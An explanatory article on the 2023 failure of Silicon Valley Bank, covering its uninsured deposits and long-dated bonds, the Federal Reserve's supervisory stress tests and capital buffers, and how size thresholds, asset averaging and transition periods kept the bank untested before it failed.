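# Silicon Valley Bank's failure and the blind spots of supervisory stress tests

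## How Silicon Valley Bank failed and what a supervisory stress test does

Silicon Valley Bank was a California bank that served technology and life-science companies, many of them young firms funded by venture capital. State regulators closed it on 10 March 2023, two days after it announced a loss on a sale of bonds. Its parent, SVB Financial Group, had about $212 billion in assets, nearly all of them in the bank. At the time, the bank was the largest in the United States to fail since Washington Mutual in 2008.

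The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the central bank of the United States, was Silicon Valley Bank's main federal supervisor. Every year the Fed runs a supervisory stress test on large banks. It uses its own models to project how a hypothetical deep recession would affect each bank's capital, and normally uses the result to set how much capital the bank must hold. Silicon Valley Bank never took this test. People have argued since 2023 about whether it should have, and whether the test would have caught anything. The argument has some bearing on AI policy, where lawmakers use a size threshold (the amount of computation used to train a model) to decide which models a rule covers, and where developers and evaluators rely on fixed suites of tests.

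### Deposits that could leave, bonds that could not

The bank opened in 1983 and finished that year with about $18 million in assets. It grew gradually until 2019. From the end of 2018 to the end of 2021, the group's assets rose by 271 percent, compared with 29 percent for the banking industry, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of the review the Fed published after the failure.

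The growth came from start-ups' deposits. Silicon Valley Bank advertised that it served nearly half of the country's venture-backed technology and life-science companies. When one of these customers closed a funding round or went public, it usually deposited the proceeds at the bank. Interest rates were close to zero in 2021, and investors poured money into start-ups.

A bank must repay deposits whenever customers ask, and Silicon Valley Bank's customers were unusually likely to withdraw at the same time. More than half of its deposits came from venture-backed companies, which all depended on the same flow of investment for their cash. About 94 percent of its deposits were uninsured, mostly because business accounts held far more than the $250,000 that federal deposit insurance covers. A company with $20 million in a troubled bank and a payroll to meet on Friday has good reason to withdraw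 before others do, whereas a customer with $200,000 is fully insured and can wait.

The bank put a large part of this money into long-dated bonds, mostly agency mortgage-backed securities. These pass on the payments from a pool of home loans and carry a guarantee from the government or a government-backed agency. The guarantee leaves almost no risk that the buyer goes unpaid, but there is still a good deal of risk that the price falls.

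Bonds lose value when interest rates rise. Suppose a bank pays $100 for a ten-year bond that yields $2 a year and returns the $100 at the end. Rates then rise, and new ten-year bonds pay $3 a year. Nobody will pay $100 for the old bond when the same money buys a better one, so its price falls to about $91.50, where a buyer would earn 3 percent. The bond will still make every payment on time, but if the bank has to sell it now, it loses about $8.50.

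The usual measure of this sensitivity is duration, the approximate percentage by which a bond's price falls when interest rates rise by one percentage point. The bond in the example has a duration of about 9, so the estimated fall is 9 percent, close to the true 8.5 percent. The estimate is less accurate for larger rate changes. Longer bonds have higher durations because the owner is locked into the old rate for more years. At the end of 2022, the largest part of Silicon Valley Bank's bond portfolio had an average duration of 6.2 years. That part was worth roughly $91 billion at cost, based on the shares the Fed reports, so each further percentage-point rise in interest rates would reduce its market value by about $5.6 billion.

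Whether such a loss appears in a bank's accounts depends on the label the bank gives the bond when it buys it. Available-for-sale (AFS) securities are bonds the bank may sell, and the balance sheet carries them at market value. Held-to-maturity (HTM) securities are bonds the bank intends, and is able, to keep until the borrower repays them. The balance sheet carries those at amortised cost, which is the purchase price with small scheduled adjustments, whatever the market thinks of them. In both cases the gap between cost and a lower market value is an unrealised loss for as long as the bank still owns the bond. The bank must disclose it in its financial statements, but for HTM bonds it leaves the balance sheet untouched. (For AFS bonds there was a further wrinkle: banks of this size could choose to leave such losses out of their regulatory capital.)

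The idea behind the HTM label is sensible. A bank that waits ten years gets its $100 back, and the only penalty for having bought too early is low income over those years. But the bank can wait only if its depositors do too. The label is also hard to undo. If a bank sells part of its HTM portfolio, it must generally reclassify the rest as AFS and mark it to market at once. Silicon Valley Bank held 78 percent of its securities as HTM, so it had little room to change course when rates moved.

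The Fed raised its policy rate from near zero in March 2022 to above 4.5 percent by February 2023. Higher rates cut the market value of the bank's bonds and, as the Federal Reserve noted in the summary of its review, squeezed the bank's income. They also made investors more cautious, so venture funding fell sharply in the second half of 2022. Start-ups that could no longer raise money kept spending what they had, which drained the bank's deposits. A rate rise hurts every bank that owns long bonds, but at Silicon Valley Bank it also led depositors to withdraw money, which took away the bank's ability to hold those bonds to maturity.

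The Fed's review compared the group with its peers as of the end of 2022. The peers are American bank holding companies with more than $100 billion in assets, excluding the largest ones, which the Fed supervises in a separate programme.

| End of 2022, percent | SVB Financial Group | Peer average |
|---|---|---|
| Loans, share of total assets | 35 | 58 |
| Securities, share of total assets | 55 | 25 |
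| HTM securities, share of all securities | 78 | 42 |
| Deposits, share of total liabilities | 89 | 82 |
| Uninsured deposits, share of all deposits | 94 | 41 |
| CET1 ratio | 12 | 10 |

Five of these rows show that Silicon Valley Bank was unusual, and the rows on securities and uninsured deposits show that it was fragile. The last row makes it look safer than its peers.

The CET1 ratio in that row is the stress test's central measure. It is common equity tier 1 capital, roughly shareholders' equity after regulatory adjustments, divided by risk-weighted assets. Capital is the part of the bank's funding that belongs to its owners, not a cash reserve, and it absorbs losses before depositors do. The risk weights depend on the type of asset. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) lists the main weights as zero for Treasury securities, 50 percent for most mortgages and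 100 percent for most corporate loans.

A bank with $10 of capital and $100 of corporate loans has a capital ratio of 10 percent. If it swaps half the loans for long Treasury bonds, its risk-weighted assets drop to $50 and its ratio doubles to 20 percent, although it has taken on the risk in the example above. The weights reflect the chance that a borrower fails to pay and do not change when a bond's market price does. This probably explains part of Silicon Valley Bank's comfortable 12 percent ratio, because the bank held few loans and many government-backed bonds. Its capital also did not yet reflect most of the losses on those bonds.

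### 8 to 10 March 2023

The trouble was public knowledge. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, had been increasing their bets against the group since April 2022, about when its unrealised losses began to grow. On 22 February 2023 the *Financial Times* ran an article about its large securities portfolio. But most professional observers stayed calm. On 1 March, twelve of the equity analysts who covered the group rated its shares a "buy", eleven a "hold" and one a "sell", and Moody's had not changed the group's credit rating since 2007.

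On Wednesday 8 March the group announced that it had sold $21 billion of available-for-sale securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion. It planned to raise $2.25 billion by selling new shares and to increase its term borrowing by $15 billion, to $30 billion. It told investors to expect lower growth and acknowledged that Moody's and S&P might cut its ratings. The plan to sell low-yielding bonds and cover the loss with new equity was coherent, but the timing was very bad. On the same day Silvergate Capital, the parent of another California bank, said that it would wind itself up.

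A loss of $1.8 billion would not by itself sink a bank of this size, but according to the Fed's review, uninsured depositors read the announcement as a sign of distress. Their reaction was understandable, because the sale turned an unrealised loss into a real one, and the published accounts showed that the bank had unrealised losses on a much larger stock of HTM bonds.

On Thursday 9 March, customers withdrew more than $40 billion. That evening and the next morning, the bank told its supervisors that it expected to lose over $100 billion more on Friday. The actual and expected withdrawals together equaled about 85 percent of its deposits. The Federal Reserve compared this with the 2008 failures of Wachovia, which lost about $10 billion over eight days, and Washington Mutual, which lost $19 billion over sixteen. Silicon Valley Bank's depositors were few and large, and they knew one another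 well, often through the same venture investors. The official reviews disagree on how much social media contributed to the run.

The bank had neither the cash nor the collateral to pay. A solvent bank in this position can borrow from the Fed's discount window against good collateral, such as government-backed bonds. But Silicon Valley Bank had not tested its access to the window in 2022, and it lacked the collateral and operational arrangements to use it quickly. The Fed's review concluded that better preparation would probably have made the bank's failure more orderly without preventing it. On the morning of Friday 10 March, the California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation closed the bank and appointed the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation as receiver. The parent group later went bankrupt.

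The bank weakened over more than a year and then collapsed in about two days. The stress test deals with a slow loss of capital and has little to do with such a sudden collapse.

### From scenario to capital ratio

The Fed first ran such a test in 2009, during the financial crisis, to find out which large banks needed more capital, and in 2012 it adopted a rule that made the test annual. In the early years banks could pass or fail, and some large ones did badly. The Straits Times' *What are the US Fed's bank 'stress tests' and what's new* (2026), an explainer by Reuters, reports that Deutsche Bank's American subsidiary failed in 2015, 2016 and 2018. In 2020 the Fed replaced the pass-or-fail grade with a number for each bank. The test now covers banking groups with $100 billion or more in assets, though the 2018 Act and the 2019 tailoring rule loosened the requirements for the smaller ones,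 letting many of them take it only every other year.

Each test begins with the severely adverse scenario, a hypothetical path for the economy. In the 2026 version, unemployment rises by 5.5 percentage points to 10 percent and output shrinks by 4.6 percent from peak to trough (Federal Reserve, 2026). House prices fall by 30 percent, commercial property prices by 39 percent and share prices by 58 percent. Interest rates also fall, with the three-month Treasury yield dropping to 0.1 percent and the ten-year yield dropping by 1.8 percentage points to 2.3 percent. Banks with large trading operations also face a sudden market shock and the default of their largest trading partner.

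The Fed then feeds this path into its own models, together with detailed data that each bank must report on its loans, securities and income. The models project losses, revenues and expenses for nine quarters. In a recession, people who lose their jobs may default on credit cards and mortgages, and falling property prices reduce what a lender recovers when a developer defaults. The Fed sets these losses against the income the bank would still earn, and the result each quarter adds to the bank's capital or reduces it.

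Bond values also affect the result. When interest rates fall, existing bonds gain value, and for certain large banks, gains on AFS securities count as capital. According to the Fed's account of the 2026 results, rates fell less in that year's scenario than in the 2025 one, so the banks booked smaller gains on their AFS bonds and ended up with somewhat less capital than they otherwise would have. A large holding of long government-backed bonds can help a bank in a scenario where rates fall.

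To keep the test manageable, the Fed also assumes that each bank's balance sheet stays the same size for all nine quarters. Morrison Foerster's *Federal Reserve Board Establishes Stress Capital Buffer for Large Banks* explains that this assumption dates from 2020, and that the Fed had previously assumed growth. Both assumptions are meant to test whether a bank could keep lending through a recession. The projection therefore includes nothing like the run on 9 March, when Silicon Valley Bank lost about a quarter of its deposits in a day.

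These steps produce a projected path for the CET1 ratio, and its lowest point matters most. In 2026 the Fed tested 32 banks and projected nearly $708 billion of losses. Their combined ratio was projected to fall from 12.8 percent to a low of 11.2 percent, then recover to 12.7 percent by the first quarter of 2028. Every bank stayed above the required minimum of 4.5 percent throughout the projection.

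### The stress capital buffer

The depth of the fall determines how much capital a bank must carry in ordinary times. The Federal Reserve's *Regulations Q, Y, and YY* (2020) brought in the stress capital buffer, in place of a flat 2.5 percent that had applied to every large bank. The formula is short:

**Stress capital buffer = the larger of 2.5 percent and (starting CET1 ratio − lowest projected CET1 ratio + four quarters of planned dividends)**

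All the terms are percentages of risk-weighted assets. The formula includes dividends because banks kept paying them well into the crisis of 2007 to 2009, while losses mounted.

Suppose a bank starts with a CET1 ratio of 12 percent and the Fed projects a low point of 8.9 percent, a fall of 3.1 points. The bank plans dividends worth 0.6 percent of its risk-weighted assets over the next year, so its buffer is 3.7 percent. Added to the 4.5 percent minimum, that makes a requirement of 8.2 percent. If a second bank's ratio falls by only 1.2 points and it plans dividends of 0.5 percent, the sum is 1.7 percent. That is below the 2.5 percent floor, so its buffer is set at 2.5 percent. The very largest banks also face a surcharge of at least 1 percent because of their importance to the financial system. A bank is allowed to fall below its total requirement, but the Fed then restricts its dividends,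 share buybacks and discretionary bonuses until it has rebuilt its capital.

The buffers vary widely. In the Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026), JPMorgan Chase has a buffer of 2.5 percent, Citigroup 3.6 percent and DB USA, the American arm of Deutsche Bank, 11.5 percent. Fourteen of the 33 companies listed are at the floor. Two of them are there because they have not yet received a buffer based on a test, including First Citizens, which bought most of what remained of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023.

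The lowest requirement a large bank can have is therefore 7 percent, which applies to a bank at the floor with no surcharge. Less than three months before it failed, Silicon Valley Bank's group reported 12 percent.

The Fed has recently amended the formula, though the change has not yet taken effect. The buffer is based on a single year's result, and results vary as scenarios, models and balance sheets change. Banks complain that this makes it hard to plan. In April 2025 the Fed proposed using the average of the last two tests, in *Modifications to the Capital Plan Rule and Stress Capital Buffer Requirement*. In the Fed's example, a bank's capital ratio falls by 3.5 percentage points in one test and 5.5 in the next. The average is 4.5, and adding 1.5 for dividends gives a buffer of 6 percent, compared with 7 percent under the existing rule. The 2.5 percent floor and the yearly update of the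 dividend part remain.

In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) froze all existing buffers until 2027 so that it could first consider public comments on its models. The results of the 2026 test therefore did not change any bank's requirement. On 30 September the Federal Reserve (2026) adopted the final changes. Campbell (2026), in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*, reported a vote of six to one for a package that includes the two-year average and yearly public comment on the scenarios and models. The averaging starts with the 2028 test, according to the Levy Economics Institute.

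In its proposal, the Fed estimated that two-year averaging would cut the volatility of buffers by about 17 percent across all tested banks, and three-year averaging by roughly 40 percent. It chose two years because, it acknowledged, a longer average would be slower to reflect a bank's rapid expansion into something risky. The Levy Economics Institute makes the same objection to two-year averaging. An average harmlessly smooths results that only fluctuate, but it always lags behind results that trend upwards. If a bank's projected fall goes from 2 points to 4 and then to 6, the latest test alone would put 6 points into the buffer, while the two-year average would put in 5.

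Averaging would currently make requirements slightly stricter, because the projected fall for the tested banks as a group shrank from 2.8 points in 2024 to 1.6 in 2026. The lag from averaging would matter most for a bank that changes fast, as Silicon Valley Bank did when it tripled in size between 2019 and 2021.

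## How size thresholds and transition periods kept the bank out of the test

Silicon Valley Bank's assets passed $100 billion, the size at which the supervisory stress test applies, around the end of 2020. The bank failed more than two years later without having taken the test. Congress had raised a size threshold in 2018, soon after the bank reached the old one. The Fed also measured size by an average that lags behind a growing bank's actual assets, and it gave newly covered banks a long time to prepare. The common explanation that Congress exempted banks of this size in 2018 is therefore only partly right.

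### The threshold

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which required the Fed to write stricter rules for every bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets. (A bank holding company owns a bank, as SVB Financial Group owned Silicon Valley Bank.) These rules, called enhanced prudential standards, covered capital, liquidity, stress testing and "resolution" plans, in which a firm explains how it could be wound up in an orderly way. The rules applied automatically at $50 billion, but the Fed could choose to vary them according to a bank's riskiness, complexity or size.

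The group had about $57 billion at the end of 2018, so it had not been above this threshold for long when Congress raised it. On 2 July 2018, the Fed gave the group extra time to comply with some of the requirements. Four days later, the Fed published a statement on the 2018 Act that made the extension irrelevant, as the Fed notes in its review of the failure.

The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* (2023) describes what the 2018 Act changed. Banks with more than $250 billion in assets automatically stayed under the stricter rules, as did any bank that international regulators had designated as important to the global financial system. Banks with $50 billion to $100 billion were exempted from most of the rules. For banks in between, the Fed could apply most of the individual standards if doing so would promote financial stability or the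 bank's soundness. The Act also required the Fed to adjust its rules to differences among banks, which Dodd-Frank had only allowed.

The Act let the Fed test banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets less often, but it did not exempt them. The claim that it exempted banks below $250 billion is much closer to the truth for those with $50 billion to $100 billion, which included Silicon Valley Bank in 2018 and 2019. The Act released the bank from the Fed's test when it had $57 billion in assets. By the time it had $200 billion, the Fed's own rules still kept it out.

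The Act also raised the asset threshold for company-run stress tests, in which a bank makes its own projections and reports the results, from $10 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank had run these tests every year from 2014 to 2018, but after that it no longer had to. It therefore had fewer stress-testing duties with $100 billion in assets than as a much smaller bank.

The Fed carried out the Act through the 2019 tailoring rule, which sorts large banks into four categories. Total assets do most of the sorting. The requirements begin at $100 billion and step up at $250 billion and again at $700 billion, and the global systemically important banks form the top category. The Fed also looks at four other indicators:

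- cross-jurisdictional activity, which is roughly the bank's business with other countries;
- off-balance-sheet exposure, such as credit lines that customers have not yet drawn;
- nonbank assets, meaning what the group holds outside its banks;
- weighted short-term wholesale funding, which is short-term borrowing from large lenders and markets, with more weight on the sources that are likeliest to disappear.

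A high score on one of these measures can move a bank into a stricter category than its assets alone would. Silicon Valley Bank's group did not score high enough, so it was in Category IV, the least strict. The Fed required a supervisory stress test for Category IV every two years instead of every year, and it dropped or softened several other requirements.

Under the older rules, a bank with $10 billion of foreign exposure on its balance sheet faced the same strict capital accounting as a bank with $250 billion in assets, whatever its total size. Silicon Valley Bank had a subsidiary in London and a joint venture in Shanghai, and the Fed's staff calculated that its foreign exposure passed $10 billion in the second quarter of 2020. By then the Fed had replaced that trigger with the four categories, which gave foreign exposure much less weight. Under the older rules, the bank would have faced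 the strict accounting with about a third of the assets normally needed.

Because the enhanced standards apply to bank holding companies, they also left a gap that no size threshold would have closed. Signature Bank, a New York bank that failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank, had no holding company, so most of the standards did not apply to it.

### The four-quarter average

For these purposes, the Fed measures a bank's size by its average assets over the last four quarters. This way, a bank doesn't have to build a whole compliance department when one customer's large deposit pushes it over a threshold for a few weeks. The average is close to the latest figure if the bank's size is stable, but well below it if the bank is growing fast.

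Suppose a bank ends four successive quarters with assets of $70 billion, $85 billion, $100 billion and $120 billion. It reached $100 billion in the third quarter, but its four-quarter average at the end of the fourth is only about $94 billion. If it ends the fifth quarter with $140 billion, the average rises to about $111 billion. The bank then crosses the threshold, two quarters after its assets reached $100 billion, and has grown by 40 percent in that time.

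When a bank adds the same amount of assets every quarter, its four-quarter average trails its latest figure by one and a half quarters of growth. The Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, another chapter of its review, lists the assets shown on Silicon Valley Bank's applications to the Fed, which were mostly for permission to invest abroad. They were $113.8 billion on an application from January 2021 and $188.3 billion on one from October of that year. At that growth rate of about $25 billion a quarter, the bank's four-quarter average would have been about $37 billion below its latest figure.

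The Fed had records of the bank's growth, but it assigned firms to categories based on their average assets over time. According to the second part of the Congressional Research Service's briefing, the Fed first listed the group as a Category IV firm in November 2021. By then, the bank had nearly twice the minimum assets for Category IV.

### The transition periods

Under the stress test rule, a bank that crosses the $100 billion threshold by 30 September must comply from 1 January of the second calendar year after that. Silicon Valley Bank's group crossed it in 2021, so it had to comply from 1 January 2023. But the Fed tests Category IV banks only in even-numbered years, so the group's first test would have come in 2024. The Fed would have told the group the size of its first stress capital buffer by 30 June 2024, and the buffer would have taken effect on 1 October 2024, almost nineteen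 months after the bank failed. Until then, the group's buffer would have stayed at the flat 2.5 percent.

Capital planning had a shorter timetable. The group had to follow the Fed's capital planning rule from 1 January 2022 and submit its first plan by 5 April of that year. In a capital plan, a bank sets out its expected sources and uses of capital over the next nine quarters, both in normal conditions and under stress. The bank writes this plan itself, and the Fed makes its own projection separately. The group had also started sending the Fed the detailed data reports used in the supervisory test in 2021, three years before the Fed was due to run that test on the group.

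A transition period gives a bank that is new to the stress test time to hire people, build reporting systems and improve data that may well be poor at first. Two or three years of preparation do little harm when a bank is growing at an ordinary pace, because it will look much the same at the end. But Silicon Valley Bank grew from about $114 billion to more than $200 billion in assets during its transition, and interest rates rose steeply over the same period.

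Which of these features mattered most? One way to find out is to change them one at a time and leave the others alone.

Yearly tests for Category IV would have brought SVB Financial Group's first test forward only to 2023. The Fed notifies banks of their capital buffers by the end of June, and the bank failed in March. So the two-year cycle, which critics of the 2019 rule often cite, was not by itself the reason the bank went untested before it failed.

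Using average assets to measure the bank's size probably did not delay its compliance date either. The bank seems to have passed $100 billion in actual assets late in 2020, after that year's 30 September cut-off, and a bank that crosses after the cut-off waits a year longer. If the rule had used actual assets, the compliance date would still have been 1 January 2023. That was luck, in a sense, because averaging can delay compliance by a full year, as it does for a bank that passes the threshold in July but whose average follows in December.

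If the transition had been one year shorter, the group would have been tested before it failed. It would have had to comply with the stress test rules from January 2022, as it did with capital planning, and 2022 was a test year. It would have received a result that June and possibly a larger capital buffer from October, five months before the run.

Keeping the old $50 billion threshold would have brought the test forward the most. The table compares the counterfactual for this case in the Fed's review with what happened. The asset figures for 2019 to 2021 come from the bank's and the group's applications, so their dates may be off by a few weeks.

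| Year | Assets | Under the rules in force | Under the rules before the 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About $57 billion at year-end | Last required company-run test | Company-run tests continue, with a second one each year; stress-test data reports begin |
| 2019 | $62 billion in August | No test | First capital plan due by 5 April |
| 2020 | About $114 billion around year-end | No test | First supervisory stress test and stress capital buffer |
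| 2021 | $142 billion early in the year, $188 billion by October | Stress-test data reports begin; Fed lists the group in Category IV | Second supervisory test |
| 2022 | More than $200 billion at year-end | First capital plan due by 5 April; no test | Third supervisory test |
| 2023 | About $212 billion | Bank fails in March, untested | Fourth supervisory test due |
| 2024 | – | First supervisory test; buffer effective 1 October | Fifth supervisory test due |

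The group took no supervisory tests before it failed, but would have taken three under the old rules. The old system also had transition periods, so a bank that had passed $50 billion by 2018 would have waited until 2020 for its first test. But a long wait matters less when it starts at $50 billion, because the bank has time to finish it before growing very large.

For the company-run tests in the last column, the group would have had to design stress scenarios around its own weaknesses, which the Fed does not do in its common scenario. The Fed's review suggests that this might have helped the bank find risks specific to itself, though a bank is unlikely to write a scenario about a weakness it does not see.

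The table's counterfactual applies the old rules to a bank that grew under the new ones, and the Fed acknowledges a version of this problem. Had the old criteria remained in force, Silicon Valley Bank might have held down its assets or its foreign business to stay below the thresholds and avoid the heavier requirements. If the old rules had slowed its growth, though, that would have been a benefit of a kind.

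### Size cut-offs inside supervision

Stress tests are one part of how the Fed supervises a bank. Examiners read the bank's records, question its managers and order it to fix the problems they find. Silicon Valley Bank's size also determined how much attention examiners gave it.

The Fed groups banks into portfolios, mostly by size, and each portfolio has its own staff and methods. Until 2021 a team for regional banks supervised Silicon Valley Bank. As the bank outgrew that portfolio, it moved to the one for large and foreign banks, whose management group first discussed it in May 2021. The regional team had examined the company's corporate governance in 2019. When the large-bank team examined it in 2022, it found major weaknesses in executive pay and in the board's oversight, none of which the earlier examination had uncovered. The bank may have got worse in those three years, but the difference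 is consistent with the idea that supervisors missed problems under the lighter regime.

The Fed sorted the banks in its large-bank portfolio into cohorts to allocate staff, and it put SVB Financial Group in cohort 4, the lowest. In September 2022, six months before the bank failed, the Fed's senior supervisors heard in a presentation that this placement gave the group fewer examination resources. The group had more than $200 billion in assets at the time.

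The clearest example concerns the unrealised losses. The Fed conducts "horizontal" reviews, in which examiners put the same questions to many banks and compare the answers. In August 2022 the managers of the large-bank portfolio went through the results of two such reviews of capital. Silicon Valley Bank's group took part in the lighter one, which covered topics such as internal audit and the accounting for expected loan losses, and did worse than average. The material on the other, a fuller examination, discussed accumulated other comprehensive income (AOCI), the account in which unrealised losses on AFS bonds build up, but only for the banks in that examination. The Federal Reserve says the group was not included because of its size.

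The Fed's 2022 review of liquidity across large banks did not include the group either. When the managers discussed that review, they noted that banks' internal liquidity stress tests deserved closer attention because the Fed had relaxed or removed the liquidity coverage ratio for some banks in 2019. That description fit Category IV banks, including Silicon Valley Bank.

Some Fed staff had noticed the group's losses. The Fed's analysts write surveillance reports that do not follow the same size cut-offs. In June 2022, two months before the discussion of AOCI, one of these reports listed the banks with the largest unrealised losses relative to their CET1 capital. The group was on the list and was bigger than every bank ranked above it. In February 2023, staff used the group as an example when they briefed the Fed's Board on the effects of rising rates. But the size rules left the bank out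 of the examination where supervisors would have set its losses against its capital and compared it with its peers. The Fed's own review found it unclear how far, if at all, the surveillance work had influenced supervision.

### The case for lighter rules, and the reply

Lawmakers had some good reasons for the 2018 Act. The enhanced standards exist to contain systemic risk, the danger that one bank's failure damages the rest of the financial system. Supporters of the Act argued that a bank with less than $250 billion in assets posed less of this risk, and so did not need rules as strict as those for a bank ten times its size.

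Banks also say that the compliance staff, risk systems, stress-testing and reporting required once they cross $100 billion in assets can cost tens of millions of dollars a year, according to Reuters' *US Fed plans to raise bank oversight thresholds, sources say* (2026). At $50 million a year, the cost to a bank with $100 billion in assets would be 0.05 percent of its assets. A bank could bear that, but it is enough to make one with $95 billion hesitate over a merger that would take it past the threshold.

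By the Fed's indicators, Silicon Valley Bank looked like a bank whose failure the financial system could absorb. It had no large trading business, and the bank itself held more than 98 percent of the group's assets, so there was no complex network of other companies to wind down. The group did cross one threshold in December 2022, when its average short-term wholesale funding passed $50 billion. That made it subject to a reduced form of the liquidity coverage ratio, but because of a transition period, the requirement would have started only in the fourth quarter of 2023.

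On the weekend after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the authorities feared that runs would spread to other banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, after consulting the Fed and the Treasury Secretary, invoked the systemic risk exception, a legal provision that let it guarantee the uninsured deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank as well as the insured ones. The use of this emergency power is evidence against treating banks of this size as less of a systemic concern, as the government had done for the previous five years.

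The Congressional Research Service distinguishes between interconnectedness and contagion. An interconnected bank endangers others because they have lent to it or traded with it, and the Fed's indicators are largely meant to measure this risk. Contagion can spread between banks that have no dealings with each other if they resemble one another. Silicon Valley Bank arguably endangered others in this second way, because depositors elsewhere saw it fail and wondered whether their own bank had the same problem.

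This seems the stronger argument, at least against the current indicators. None of the five indicators measures a bank's share of uninsured deposits, how closely its depositors are connected, or how much it has lost on its bonds. An indicator based on uninsured deposits would have identified Silicon Valley Bank at any size, since its uninsured share was more than double the peer average.

But the argument does not show that $50 billion was the right threshold. If contagion depends on resemblance and fear, a smaller bank could start it too, and a lower threshold would cover many stable banks along with a few fragile ones. Supporters of lighter rules can also reply that the enhanced standards cover a fairly narrow set of issues, and that ordinary supervision, which applies to banks of every size, was the natural way to detect interest-rate risk and a concentrated deposit base. The official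 reviews disagree about how much the lighter rules contributed to the failure.

### Where the thresholds stand in late 2026

The 2019 dollar thresholds are still in force, and the current plan is to raise them. Neither Congress nor the Fed has lowered them since the failure, although the Fed could have tightened many of the requirements for banks above $100 billion without a new law.

Michelle Bowman (2026), the Fed's Vice Chair for Supervision, set out her programme in *Modernizing supervision and regulation*, a speech to California bankers on 7 January. She suggested adjusting the thresholds in line with nominal GDP, the value of everything the economy produces at current prices, so that they would rise with both growth and inflation. Banking Dive reported that the Republican representatives French Hill and Andy Barr put forward a package of banking bills on the same day that would write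 this adjustment into law.

In September, four people with knowledge of the plan told Reuters that the Fed intended to raise the top threshold from $700 billion to nearly $1 trillion, and the threshold for some other requirements from $100 billion to nearly $150 billion. Pinnacle Financial Partners and one or two other banks with between $100 billion and $150 billion in assets could then face fewer requirements, while Western Alliance and Zions could grow past $100 billion without facing all the requirements that now begin there. The sources also expected a wave of mergers among mid-sized banks that had stayed small to avoid the rules. Critics of consolidation object that this would reduce competition and harm consumers.

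Bowman confirmed part of this on 6 October, when she said the Board would consider proposals later in the year to update fixed-dollar thresholds and then adjust them every five years. She said the Board would also look at the categories for large banks, but she gave no new figures for them, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026), a law firm's summary of the speech. An analyst quoted in The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says* welcomed the idea because banks would no longer risk stricter supervision just for growing in line with the economy.

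Indexing the threshold would have delayed Silicon Valley Bank's entry by only a few months, because the bank grew from $100 billion to $150 billion in well under a year. The complaint about a fixed threshold is still reasonable, since rising prices and output slowly extend the rules to banks that lawmakers never had in mind. A higher threshold would matter more for a bank that had Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses but stopped growing at $140 billion, since it could stay outside some of the requirements for good.

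In her October speech, Bowman also questioned whether asset size is the right criterion. She cited the $10 billion limit for community banks, which can push a simple lender into a tier meant for more complex firms. She accepted that a bank's activities and risks could justify moving it in either direction. The same reasoning would support stricter treatment for a bank that is small for its category but unusually exposed to a run, though the reported plans contain no such measure. The Fed was still developing its threshold proposal when Bowman testified on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026).

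## Why the Federal Reserve's scenarios had interest rates falling

On 10 February 2022, the Federal Reserve (2022) released the scenarios for that year's supervisory stress test. Consumer prices had just risen at an annual rate of about 8 percent, and the Fed would begin raising interest rates five weeks later. Yet in the severely adverse scenario, short-term rates stayed near zero for three years and long-term rates fell.

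The Federal Reserve (2023) released the next set of scenarios on 9 February 2023. Its policy rate was by then above 4.5 percent, and in the new scenario short-term rates fell back almost to zero. The run on Silicon Valley Bank came four weeks after the release.

The Fed describes its scenarios as hypothetical, and it was not predicting the conditions in them. Interest rates fell in the scenarios because of the Fed's method for writing them, which starts with unemployment.

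### From unemployment to interest rates

The Federal Reserve's *Policy Statement on the Scenario Design Framework for Stress Testing* (2013) prescribes a "recession approach", in which the severely adverse scenario resembles a severe postwar American recession. The Fed had considered starting from a forecast instead and picking an outcome with, say, a 1 or 5 percent chance of happening. It preferred the recession approach because that approach guarantees a certain severity and is easier to explain.

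The Fed sets the scenario's unemployment path first. The rate normally rises by 3 to 5 percentage points over six to eight quarters, as it did in the four severe recessions of the preceding half-century. If that leaves it below 10 percent, the Fed usually sets it at 10 percent instead. The Fed's *Amendments to Policy Statement on the Scenario Design Framework for Stress Testing* (2019) allowed a smaller rise in some conditions and added a guide for house prices, but kept this basic structure.

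The Fed then chooses the other variables to fit the rise in unemployment. House prices take some judgement, because they fall in some recessions and not in others. Short-term interest rates are easier to choose, since central banks usually cut them when unemployment rises and inflation slows. The policy statement suggests that economic models can supply their path and mentions "interest rate feedback rules", formulas that predict the central bank's rate from the state of the economy.

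The best-known formula of this kind is the Taylor rule. One common version, with everything in percent, is:

**Policy rate = 2 + inflation + ½ × (inflation − 2) − (unemployment − normal unemployment)**

In the 2022 severely adverse scenario, unemployment peaks at 10 percent while inflation is 1.4 percent. If normal unemployment is 4 percent, the rule gives 2 + 1.4 − 0.3 − 6, or −2.9 percent. A central bank can't cut rates that far, so the policy rate stays near zero. Long-term rates tend to fall too, because investors expect short-term rates to stay low and because they buy safe government bonds in a crisis.

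The formula gives a rate near zero in the scenario only because the scenario is a recession with little inflation. Inflation averaged about 6.7 percent in 2021, and unemployment was 4.2 percent at the end of the year. With those figures, the same formula gives a policy rate of about 11 percent.

The 10 percent floor for unemployment strengthens the tilt toward falling rates when unemployment is low, because unemployment then has to rise further to reach the floor. According to the Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test 2022* (2022), it rose by 4 points in the 2021 scenario, from 6.8 percent, but by 6.5 points in the June 2020 scenario, from 3.5 percent. The Fed wanted scenarios to be harsh in a boom, when good times hide the risks that banks are taking. But inflation is also most likely to take off, and force the central bank to raise rates, when unemployment is low. The method therefore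 produces the largest recession, and so the strongest reason to cut rates, when a rate increase is a serious possibility.

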